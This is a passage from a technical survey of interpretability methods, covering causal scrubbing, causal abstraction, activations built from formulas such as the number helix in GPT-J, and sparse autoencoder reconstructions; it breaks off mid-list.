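### Limits that Redwood Research identified

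Redwood Research listed other ways a false or incomplete hypothesis can pass. For example, two features may be perfectly correlated in the dataset. If the sentences that end with a question mark are exactly the ones that start with a question word, the hypotheses "this node detects the question mark" and "this node detects the question word" permit the same swaps, unless they also specify which words the node depends on.

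The hypothesis may also leave out an inhibitory circuit, which pushes against the right answer. Scrubbing then randomises that circuit, which can improve performance and hide the damage from a mistake elsewhere. Here the effects cancel between parts of the network instead of between inputs, and the score can rise above 100%.

The test can also need inputs that the dataset doesn't contain. If a node represents an exact quantity that is different for every input, the algorithm can only swap each activation with itself, so the claim passes without a real test.

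A partial remedy for exact quantities comes close to building an activation. The researcher writes down a formula $\phi$ that predicts the activation from the input, and splits the real activation into the prediction and a remainder:

$$h(x) = \phi(x) + r(x)$$

Scrubbing keeps the prediction but takes the remainder from another input $x'$, which gives $\phi(x) + r(x')$. Suppose the formula predicts 6 and the real value is 6.5, so the remainder is 0.5. If the remainder on another input is −0.3, the network receives 5.7. When the formula misses something important, that information is in the remainder, and the swap removes it. Chan and colleagues consider swapping the remainder more informative than setting it to zero. Part of the inserted value also still comes from a real run.

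To set up this test, the researcher has to replace one node in the network's graph with a sum of two. Redwood Research allows any rewrite of the graph that gives the same outputs on the dataset. Chan and colleagues call this freedom "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". If a network's loss is zero on every input, the researcher could replace the whole graph with the constant zero. No swap could then change the result, so any hypothesis about the rewritten graph would pass. The dispute over whether the small network has an unused coordinate or two channels that cancel arises from the same freedom.

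### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, a framework from a Stanford group, also compares a network with a simpler graph, but it intervenes on both. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, start with a network $L$, an algorithm $H$, and an alignment that assigns a separate group of the network's variables to each variable of the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms, and a map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

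$$\tau\left(\text{Solve}(L_i)\right) = \text{Solve}\left(H_{\omega(i)}\right)$$

where Solve gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

Their example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm computes whether the first pair matches ($Y_1$), whether the second pair matches ($Y_2$), and then whether $Y_1$ equals $Y_2$. For a pair of pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, $Y_1$ is true and $Y_2$ is false, so the answer is "false". If we replace $Y_2$ with its value from an input whose second pair is two triangles, the algorithm's answer becomes "true".

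Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons correspond to $Y_1$ and four others to $Y_2$. Copying the second group from the other input changes the network's answer to "true" as well. This copying is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a matching change in the algorithm. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and therefore $81^3$, or 531,441, ways to choose a base input and a source for each variable, and the equation holds for all of them.

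Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this kind of alignment for directions in activation space. Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy doesn't show that the full equation holds, because this accuracy measures only whether the outputs match, while the equation also requires the intermediate variables to match.

An interchange intervention can change the value of a variable, and the algorithm then predicts a specific new output. Scrubbing makes only swaps that shouldn't affect the result under the hypothesis, so its prediction is always "no change". Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. But scrubbing also randomises the unexplained parts of the base run, which an interchange intervention leaves in place.

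Each method can therefore catch mistakes that the other misses. Interchange interventions reject the XOR hypothesis before anyone swaps anything, because the network and the hypothesis give different outputs for 01 and 10. For a mistake that only scrubbing catches, suppose every input is a pair of equal whole numbers, and the network adds them and checks whether the sum is above 7. On these inputs, that is the same as checking whether the first number is above 3. The hypothesis that the sum node depends only on the first number passes every interchange test, because each copied sum comes from an ordinary input. Scrubbing can combine the first number of (4, 4) with the second number of (1, 1). The sum is then 5, so the network gives the wrong answer and the hypothesis fails.

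*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) reaches the same conclusion more generally. It compares these two methods with a third and shows that each accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. All three methods also depend on the researcher's guesses. With causal abstraction, for example, a researcher who tests the wrong alignments may miss a real structure, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out.

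### Use in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers seem to have used the full method recently. The 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers used mean ablation instead. Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing within their theory but report no new experiments with it. A software toolkit documented in Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* includes it among its causal tests, which shows that the method is available but doesn't show that it is widely used.

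Part of the reason may be that the algorithm takes a lot of computation, since it follows every path through the interpretation separately and detailed hypotheses have many paths. Interest in complete explanations has also declined. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it can test on practical safety tasks.

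Redwood Research itself stopped doing this kind of work after the method gave discouraging results. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), recall applying it to explanations that various researchers had published. Shlegeris says the numbers were "pretty unimpressive", even for explanations the team had believed were good. Both now think Redwood should have worked on something else at the time. They object mainly to the explanations rather than the test, and Shlegeris still considers the definition of a faithful explanation they developed in this period "pretty reasonable".

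Ryan Greenblatt's unpublished work suggested the same thing. He studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was", and found many small heuristics that he could not summarise simply. He argues that researchers often show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour and then present it as the explanation, without measuring how much of the behaviour it accounts for.

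## Building activations from a mathematical formula

Causal scrubbing always inserts something recorded from a real run, even if only the remainder that a formula leaves unexplained. In the constructed-activation test, the researcher drops that remainder and computes the whole vector from the formula.

The most developed example is about arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how three mid-sized language models add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J gets 80.5% of these sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Most of the analysis is of GPT-J, because its MLP layers have a simpler design than Llama's.

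### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer for every number from 0 to 360. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves, to look for patterns that repeat as the number increases. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 takes the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it depends only on the units digit. A wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Between 0 and 99, the activations also moved along a roughly straight line as the number increased.

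Waves like these are weak evidence that a model uses them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same periods in every language model they examined, in older word-vector systems, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. They also prove that a strong wave isn't enough for a linear probe to recover the corresponding property. For example, suppose a single value represents each number $n = 2m + r$, where $r$ is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones:

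$$e(n) = r + Bm$$

With $B = 0.1$, the numbers 0 to 5 become 0, 1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.2 and 1.2, and a threshold of 0.5 separates odd from even. With $B = 5$, they become 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 and 11, and no threshold works. The period-2 wave is equally strong in both cases. Similarly, a real LSTM (an older type of language model) had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe on the LSTM recovered the units digit no better than chance.

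Kantamneni and Tegmark's own Fourier analysis was fragile, since the period-2 wave disappeared when they included 361 numbers instead of 360. They call the analysis preliminary and rely on interventions for their main evidence.

Their formula combines the straight line with four waves. They added a period of 100 to the other three, partly because that wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. For a number $a$, the constructed activation is

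$$\hat{h}_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. A circle combined with a straight line gives a helix, like a spring, and this version has four circles sharing one line. For $a = 37$, the linear term is 37 and the other eight values are:

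| Period | Position of 37 in the cycle | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | −0.685 | 0.729 |

The number 47 has the same values for the first three periods and differs only in the linear term and the period-100 pair.

The matrix $C$ turns these nine values into an activation, which in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers. To find $C$, Kantamneni and Tegmark expressed the real activations in terms of their top 100 principal components, the directions in which they vary most. They then used linear regression to find the 100 × 9 coefficients that best predict those components from $B(a)$, and converted the result back to the full space. They did this separately for each layer.

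### Inserting the fitted vector

The test follows the steps of activation patching. Suppose the base prompt is "12+25=" and the researcher wants the model to treat the first number as 37. They overwrite the activation at the token "12" with $\hat{h}_{37}$. If the formula captures what the model uses, the score for "62" should rise about as much as it would with the real activation for 37.

Kantamneni and Tegmark measure this rise directly:

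$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(a+b) - \text{logit}_{\text{base}}(a+b)$$

They call it a logit difference, but it compares one answer's logit in two runs, not two answers' logits in the same run, so it doesn't cancel out changes that raise all the answers' logits together. It also doesn't show how often the right answer had the highest logit.

They averaged this score over 100 pairs of prompts that the model could solve, and compared the helix with four other replacements:

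- the real activation for the number, copied whole
- the first nine principal components of that real activation
- the circles without the linear term
- a polynomial with nine terms, from $a$ to $a^9$

They repeated the test on five other tasks. Each score below is from whichever layer gave that replacement its largest effect.

| Task | Helix | Circles | Polynomial | Principal components | Real activation |
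|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding $b$ to $a$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| Subtracting 23 from $a$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| Dividing $a$ by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| Multiplying $a$ by 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| Finding $a \bmod 2$ | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Solving $x - a = 0$ for $x$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

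For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation. The circles alone have 82%, so most of the effect comes from the periodic part. The polynomial has 37%, although it has as many coefficients as the helix. Its smaller effect makes sense if the model needs the units digit, because a period-10 wave changes direction about 20 times between 0 and 99, and a polynomial of degree 9 can change direction at most eight times.

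The comparison with principal components is more surprising, because those nine values come from the real activation for that number. But principal components are the directions in which activations vary most, and the model may not use all of them for addition. The helix can do better with the same number of dimensions by including directions that matter more for addition, even though activations vary less along them.

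A formula can also fit the activations closely and still work poorly for the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to 50 principal components with an $R^2$ of 0.997, then tried adding numbers by adding their points on the line. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

### Where the helix falls short

The helix does nearly as well as the real activation on subtraction, but the principal components do better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation. The polynomial does as well as the helix on division. Dividing by 5 and rounding down mostly requires the number's approximate size, which a polynomial can represent.

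The equation is perhaps the most informative of these tasks, because its answer is just $a$. The helix has 68% of the real activation's effect on this task, so the model seems to use information that the formula leaves out even when it only has to repeat a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations probably have additional structure. The formula therefore works reasonably well for addition and subtraction but doesn't completely describe how GPT-J represents numbers.

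On $a \bmod 2$, the helix scores 1.11, compared with 0.98 for the real activation. A higher score doesn't make the helix a more accurate copy, since it can mean that the formula removed something that was lowering the score. We can produce the same effect in the small four-number network by replacing its activation with $(s, 1.5s, 0, 0)$, which keeps the sign and sets the strength to its average. For inputs with $m=1$, the output is then $2.5s$, compared with $2s$ for the real activation, so the constructed activation supports the right answer more strongly even though it has lost the input's own strength. The gap between the helix and the real activation is also small enough that it may not mean much.

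### Controls for a fitted formula

With enough coefficients, a formula can fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the helix works only because it is flexible. They shuffled the numbers before fitting, so the regression might have to predict the activation for 37 from the basis values for 82. This shuffled helix has as many coefficients as the real one, but inserting its vectors had no meaningful effect. So the order of the numbers matters, and fitting any nine functions to the same activations isn't enough.

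They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and inserted constructed activations for the other 20%. The helix and the circles still did better than the principal components. This is a stronger control in one respect, because a table of memorised activations would have no entry for the numbers left out of the fit.

In a related check, the researchers fitted only the period-100 part of the helix, leaving out the numbers ending in 3, and then looked at where the real activations for those numbers fell. The point for 93, for example, was between those for 89 and 95. Because they didn't insert any activations into the model, the check shows that the shape is continuous but not that the model uses it.

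To test whether the helix directions were necessary, they removed only those directions from the activation. This hurt performance about as much as removing the whole activation, which suggests that the model needs little else in the activation for addition. The results also held for the second number in the sum, and the main insertion results held in Pythia and Llama.

The controls don't rule out a dormant route, but one is less likely here than with distributed alignment search (DAS), because the regression is fitted to real activations without using the model's answers.

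### How much of the vector comes from the formula

The helix has 900 fitted coefficients at each layer, which seems like a lot for an activation built "from scratch". Only 800 of them affect the activation, because the other 100 multiply the period-2 sine, which is zero for every whole number.

The first number, $a$, comes before the second in the prompt, and a transformer's activation at one token can't depend on later tokens. There are therefore 100 different vectors at each layer, one for each value of $a$. Each vector has 100 components, so there are 10,000 values to predict. The formula has eight useful coefficients to fit the 100 points along each component, while a lookup table would need all 10,000 values.

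A researcher could not calculate $\hat{h}_{37}$ from the description "helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100" alone, because it doesn't specify which directions in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional space hold each circle, or how large the circles are. Training could have put the circles almost anywhere, so these details have to come from recorded activations. The researcher chooses the helix and uses regression to fit it to those activations.

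The held-out version is the strictest form of the test. In the main experiment, the regression fitted 100 real activations, including the one for 37, so $\hat{h}_{37}$ could contain a little recorded information about 37. In the held-out version, the translation comes only from other numbers, so everything specific to 37 comes from the formula.

The insertion also replaces only the first number's activation. The activations at the second number, the plus sign and the equals sign are still those the model computed, including any information from the original first number that reached them at earlier layers. Because the model still does the rest of the addition itself, the result supports only a description of how it represents one input.

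### Formulas for a whole small network

Researchers have gone further in networks trained on a single task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition: given $a$ and $b$, it had to output the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by 113. They found that its logit for each possible answer $c$ is close to

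$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right) \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

When $c$ is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1, so their sum is large. For other values of $c$, the cosines mostly differ from one another and partly cancel.

This formula has five fitted coefficients and explains 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's values, the loss on new problems fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. As with the helix on $a \bmod 2$, the formula seems to leave out some noise, but it isn't more faithful than the original.

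No layers follow the replacement, so it tests a description of the output, while the helix test also depends on whether the rest of the model can use the constructed vector. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked inside the network as well. Along each of ten directions in the MLP layer, a multiple of the cosine or sine of the sum's angle at one of the five frequencies explained 93–98% of the variance in the activations. Ablating those frequencies reduced performance to chance, and ablating the rest slightly improved it.

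They concluded that the network adds numbers by rotating around circles, a method later researchers called the Clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some similar networks use a different method, the "Pizza" algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite later work on this algorithm that describes the MLP layer as converting a wave at half the sum's angle, $\cos(w(a+b)/2)$, to $\cos(w(a+b))$ by a kind of numerical integration. Both algorithms start with numbers on circles and end with a wave in the sum, so replacing the numbers at the start or the sum at the end with ideal circles could succeed whichever algorithm the network uses.

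### From a representation to an algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J also uses a version of the Clock. In their account, attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, MLP layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19–27 turn this into an answer.

The paper has good evidence for the $a+b$ helix. At the last token, a vector built from nine functions of the sum has more effect at some layers than the first 27 principal components of the real activation. The paper also gives formulas for the inputs to 4,587 important neurons, about 1% of the total. With the formulas' values inserted and all other neurons set to their averages, the model did about 75% as well as with the real inputs to those neurons.

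The missing part is how the model gets from two helices to one. The obvious candidate is the pair of identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

On the period-10 circle, 37 has a cosine of −0.309 and a sine of −0.951, and 25 has a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. For their sum, the identities give a cosine of 0.309 and a sine of 0.951, which is the position of the units digit 2, matching 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model does something like this, but they could not isolate the calculation. The formulas describe the inputs and the output, and the Clock is a hypothesis about the step between them. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods the model uses. The helix for $a+b$ had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, and they think Llama's different MLP design may be the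 reason.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model solves arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. In this account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. The paper classifies one neuron, for example, as responding when the result is between 4 and 6. The right answer gets the most combined support, so no single neuron has to identify it.

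The helix test can't settle this disagreement. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 7 can detect them using the period-10 circle, so the heuristic would still work if an ideal helix replaced the activation. GPT-J's mistakes don't settle it either. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that errors of −10 were no more common on sums that require carrying, and concluded that the model probably builds the helix for $a+b$ correctly but reads it out badly. Rules based on units digits and approximate size could plausibly produce the same mistakes.

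### A circle of weekdays

The helix test follows an earlier study of the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models arrange the days in a circle, in calendar order. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and tested whether the models use the circle to answer.

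They built each replacement from the day's name and nothing else about the source prompt. If $\alpha$ is the day's number, its ideal point is

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

A linear map $P$, learned from real activations, reads the circle from the first five principal components, $W$. With $\bar{h}$ for the average activation over all prompts and $P^{+}$ for the reverse of $P$, the inserted vector is

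$$\hat{h} = \bar{h} + W^{\top} P^{+}\left(\text{circle}(\alpha) - P W \bar{h}\right)$$

The circle method keeps two dimensions of information about the day and replaces everything else with its average. In the early layers, it had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the new day. It usually did better than copying the first five principal components, but that comparison isn't quite fair. The principal-component patch kept the rest of the original activation, which may still have carried information about the old day, while the circle method replaced that information with an average.

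Engels and colleagues also inserted points across a grid inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, which suggests that the model uses a point's direction from the centre, not its distance, to determine the day.

They took these results as evidence that the circles are the basic unit of computation for this kind of modular arithmetic. However, later work shows that at least one model does not add two days by moving two steps around the circle.

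### Llama adds months as ordinary numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The months form a circle in the activations at the token for the input month. But the model combines the two inputs at the last token around layer 18, and a circle for the answer doesn't appear there reliably until layers 22–25.

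Patching between tasks supports this account. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected total in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month.

So a circle can be a sufficient description of the input day or month even though the model doesn't add by rotating around it. The constructed activation gives later layers the information that the month is August, and those layers can then convert it to the number 8. (Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently.)

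They also tested a formula for the sum itself. They trained probes on ordinary addition to find circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then used the same circles to change answers about months, days and hours. For a target total $n'$ and a period $T$, the intervention is

$$\tilde{h} = h + \left(\alpha r \sin\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T} - \hat{s}\right) w_{\sin} + \left(\alpha r \cos\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T} - \hat{c}\right) w_{\cos}$$

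where $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{c}$ are the probes' current readings, $r$ is the current radius of the circle, and $w_{\sin}$ and $w_{\cos}$ are the probes' directions. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked across all the tasks, although the probes had never seen a month or a weekday.

The intervention worked with $\alpha = 10$, which makes each circle ten times its normal size. Feucht and colleagues note that the circles alone may not fully override the model's later computation. The intervention also keeps the rest of the real activation, so it is closer to steering than to the full replacement in the helix study. The result shows that the circles influence the answer in the predicted way, but not that they are a sufficient description of the sum.

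Their most useful contribution to the dispute about algorithms was to identify and test 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP layer, that write to the directions carrying the sum. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86%.

Each of the 28 neurons works with one period. In a typical period-5 neuron, one part responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, another responds when the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, and the neuron multiplies the two responses. A single neuron like this looks like a heuristic, but the neurons for each period add up to a vector that points to the right place on the circle. The bag of heuristics and the circular representation may therefore be partly two descriptions of the same process, although this evidence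 is from Llama and doesn't show how GPT-J adds.

### Points on the curve that mean nothing

A formula usually describes more points than a researcher has tested. For example, the weekday circle includes a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, and it isn't obvious that this point represents anything in the model. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does, because adding "very early" or "very late" to a day moved its activation slightly towards the previous or next day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days. Moving an activation along this curve changed the model's output smoothly.

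Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the smooth change came from intervening near the end of the network, where an activation translates almost directly into output scores. They used the same kind of curve $\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the position around the ring, and replaced an activation $h$ for a day with average $c$ by

$$\tilde{h} = h + \sigma(u) - c$$

When they did this at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output hardly changed near each of the seven days but changed quickly between them.

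They then tested whether the points between days represent anything. Neighbouring days are 44–60° apart on the ring, but mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3°, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

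Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. Their activations moved towards the centre but stayed lined up with one of the two days. Ordinary web text also left the gaps empty. The surrounding words shifted all seven days together, and once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

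The steps arise partly because the model has a separate output token for each day, although they did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded those tokens. Weekdays are also naturally discrete, so the result may not apply to colour or temperature. But it limits what we can conclude from the original insertions. Engels and colleagues tested the circle's effect on answers about whole days, and a list of seven vectors could have explained those results just as well. There is better evidence that the helix is a curve, since it predicted useful activations for numbers that were not used to fit it. But those were all whole numbers, and the addition task does not require the model to represent fractional values such as 37.5.

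### Curves without a formula

Some studies of curved representations insert averages of recorded activations, although they sound like tests of a formula. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line.

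Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Removing these dimensions mainly hurt the model's predictions when the next token was a line break. To change the count on a particular prompt, the researchers used

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation over all tokens with count $c$. This changed the model's decision about whether to break the line, even when they limited the change to the six dimensions.

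The inserted vector comes from a table of 150 recorded averages. The experiment therefore shows that the average activation for each count contains what the model needs, but it doesn't test an equation for the curve. Gurnee and colleagues do explain the curve's shape mathematically: if a model has to keep many neighbouring values distinguishable in a few dimensions, the best curve has ripples. They showed this with an idealised circle and a simulation of particles that attract their neighbours and repel all others. This explains why such a curve might form, but they did not insert the idealised curve into Claude to test whether it would work in place of the recorded averages.

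### When a cleaner shape doesn't help

If a model uses a circle or a helix, making the shape more accurate might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using Llama 3.1 8B and two tasks that earlier work had linked to such shapes.

The first was the months task, extended to totals as high as 96. The model's initial accuracy was 36.3%, and fine-tuning on the answers raised it to 71.9%. A second method fine-tuned the model without using the answers. It only moved the representations of the month and the number to be added towards ideal circles, and it raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. Both methods made the model's circles sharper.

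Todd and colleagues then copied the sharper circles from the fine-tuned models into the original one. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions had a similarly negligible effect. The result was similar for line-breaking. Fine-tuning towards an ideal helix for the character count reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but copying the improved helix into the original model reduced it only to 12.9.

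These were recorded activations that training had pushed towards a formula, and the rest of the original activation stayed in place. The test therefore differs from Kantamneni and Tegmark's and doesn't contradict their result. They tested whether an ideal helix can preserve answers that the model already gets right, while Todd and colleagues tested whether a better shape can correct its mistakes. On the months task, copying the 16 directions that differed most between the original and fine-tuned activations recovered most of the improvement. Much of what the original model lacked was therefore outside the circles, even though training on the circles alone had produced it.

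## Building activations from lists of features

A circle or a helix describes a single quantity, such as a weekday or a number, and most of what a language model represents isn't that tidy. A more general explanation treats the whole activation as a list. On this view, a network stores each concept as a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts that are present:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

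Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant vector. Most strengths are zero on any one input. If this description is right, listing the active features and their strengths should be enough to rebuild the activation. For a prompt about the Colosseum, the list might be "Roman landmark, 7; English text, 4; sentence about a location, 3".

The difficulty of the test depends on where the list comes from. A list that a researcher reads off the real activation is much easier to turn into a working vector than one they make up from scratch or write from the prompt alone.

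### Sparse autoencoder reconstructions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) read the list off the activation. An encoder computes the strengths, and a decoder adds up the directions:

$$f = \max\left(0,\; W(h - b) + c\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

In the basic version, training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to bring $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. A penalty on the total strength pushes most strengths to zero. To test sufficiency, the researcher replaces $h$ with $\hat{h}$ and calculates the loss recovery.

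This score can make a reconstruction look better than it is. If the loss is 2 normally, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with the activation set to zero, the recovery is $(3-13)/(2-13)$, or 91%. But a rise of 1 in the loss means that the model typically gives the right token only 37% of the probability it gave before. The loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens. Many researchers therefore also report the KL divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones and is 0 only if they are identical.

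Even a good score on both measures is weak evidence that the listed features are the ones the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse on loss and KL divergence. A version whose directions could move slightly from their random starting points matched, and sometimes beat, fully trained SAEs of a standard type.

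Another reason to treat a reconstruction as a weak sufficiency test is that the encoder computes the strengths from $h$ itself. $\hat{h}$ is therefore a compressed copy of a recorded activation, and a researcher who knew only the prompt could not have produced it.

### Are reconstruction errors unusually harmful?

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, and its errors might affect the model's output more than random errors of the same size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that SAEs were missing important parts of what the model represents.

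In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A completely random error doesn't follow this pattern, and it affects GPT-2 Small less than an error that does. For the direction of the error, they therefore used the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. As a second baseline, they used the difference between two unrelated real activations.

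Over about 2 million tokens, these errors generally did nearly as much damage as SAE errors of the same size. The match was close at layer 6, but it varied considerably from layer to layer.

SAE errors therefore look ordinary by this standard, but they aren't harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is also a sum of features. An error that does as much damage as such a difference may well contain features that the SAE left out. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its length, from the original activation, which makes the error more predictable than pure noise would be. The paper also proposes that the SAE itself introduces some of the error.

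Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison directly on the larger models of 2026. In practice, researchers can avoid the problem by leaving the error in place. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this for experiments that edit features. If $D$ is the matrix of feature directions, $z$ the original strengths and $z'$ the edited ones, the new activation is

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Adding the reconstruction error back separates the effect of the edit from the damage done by the reconstruction. But it no longer tests whether the list of features is sufficient, because everything the list missed goes back into the network with the error.

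Another response is to train the SAE to preserve the model's next-token probabilities instead of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim also examined these end-to-end SAEs. Their reconstructions are often far from the original vector but have a low KL divergence, so they score better on sufficiency. As with distributed alignment search (DAS), however, the training may have found a route the network doesn't normally use, so one variant is also trained to match the activations in later layers. Lee and Heimersheim unexpectedly found that single features from end-to-end SAEs didn't influence the output more than those from ordinary SAEs.

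### Making up new combinations of features

If an activation is just a "bag" of features, a researcher should be able to fill the bag with different features and still get something the network treats as normal. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this in GPT-2 Small. Each trial had four steps:

1. Run the model on a ten-token prompt and record the residual stream at layer 1 on the last token. This is the base activation.
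2. Choose a target activation and move the base towards it in 100 steps of length 0.5.
3. At each step, run the remaining layers and measure how far the final layer's activation has moved.
4. Record the step at which that distance rises most steeply.

The final layer's activation usually changes slowly at first and then jumps. If the model treats a built target like a real activation, the jump should come at about the same step. Giglemiani and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each kind of target. Besides real activations from other prompts, the targets were:

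- **Random points**, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These use no features.
- **Random features**, which give the strengths from the base activation to features chosen at random.
- **Sparsity-matched features**, which replace each active feature with one of the ten that are most similar in how often they are active.
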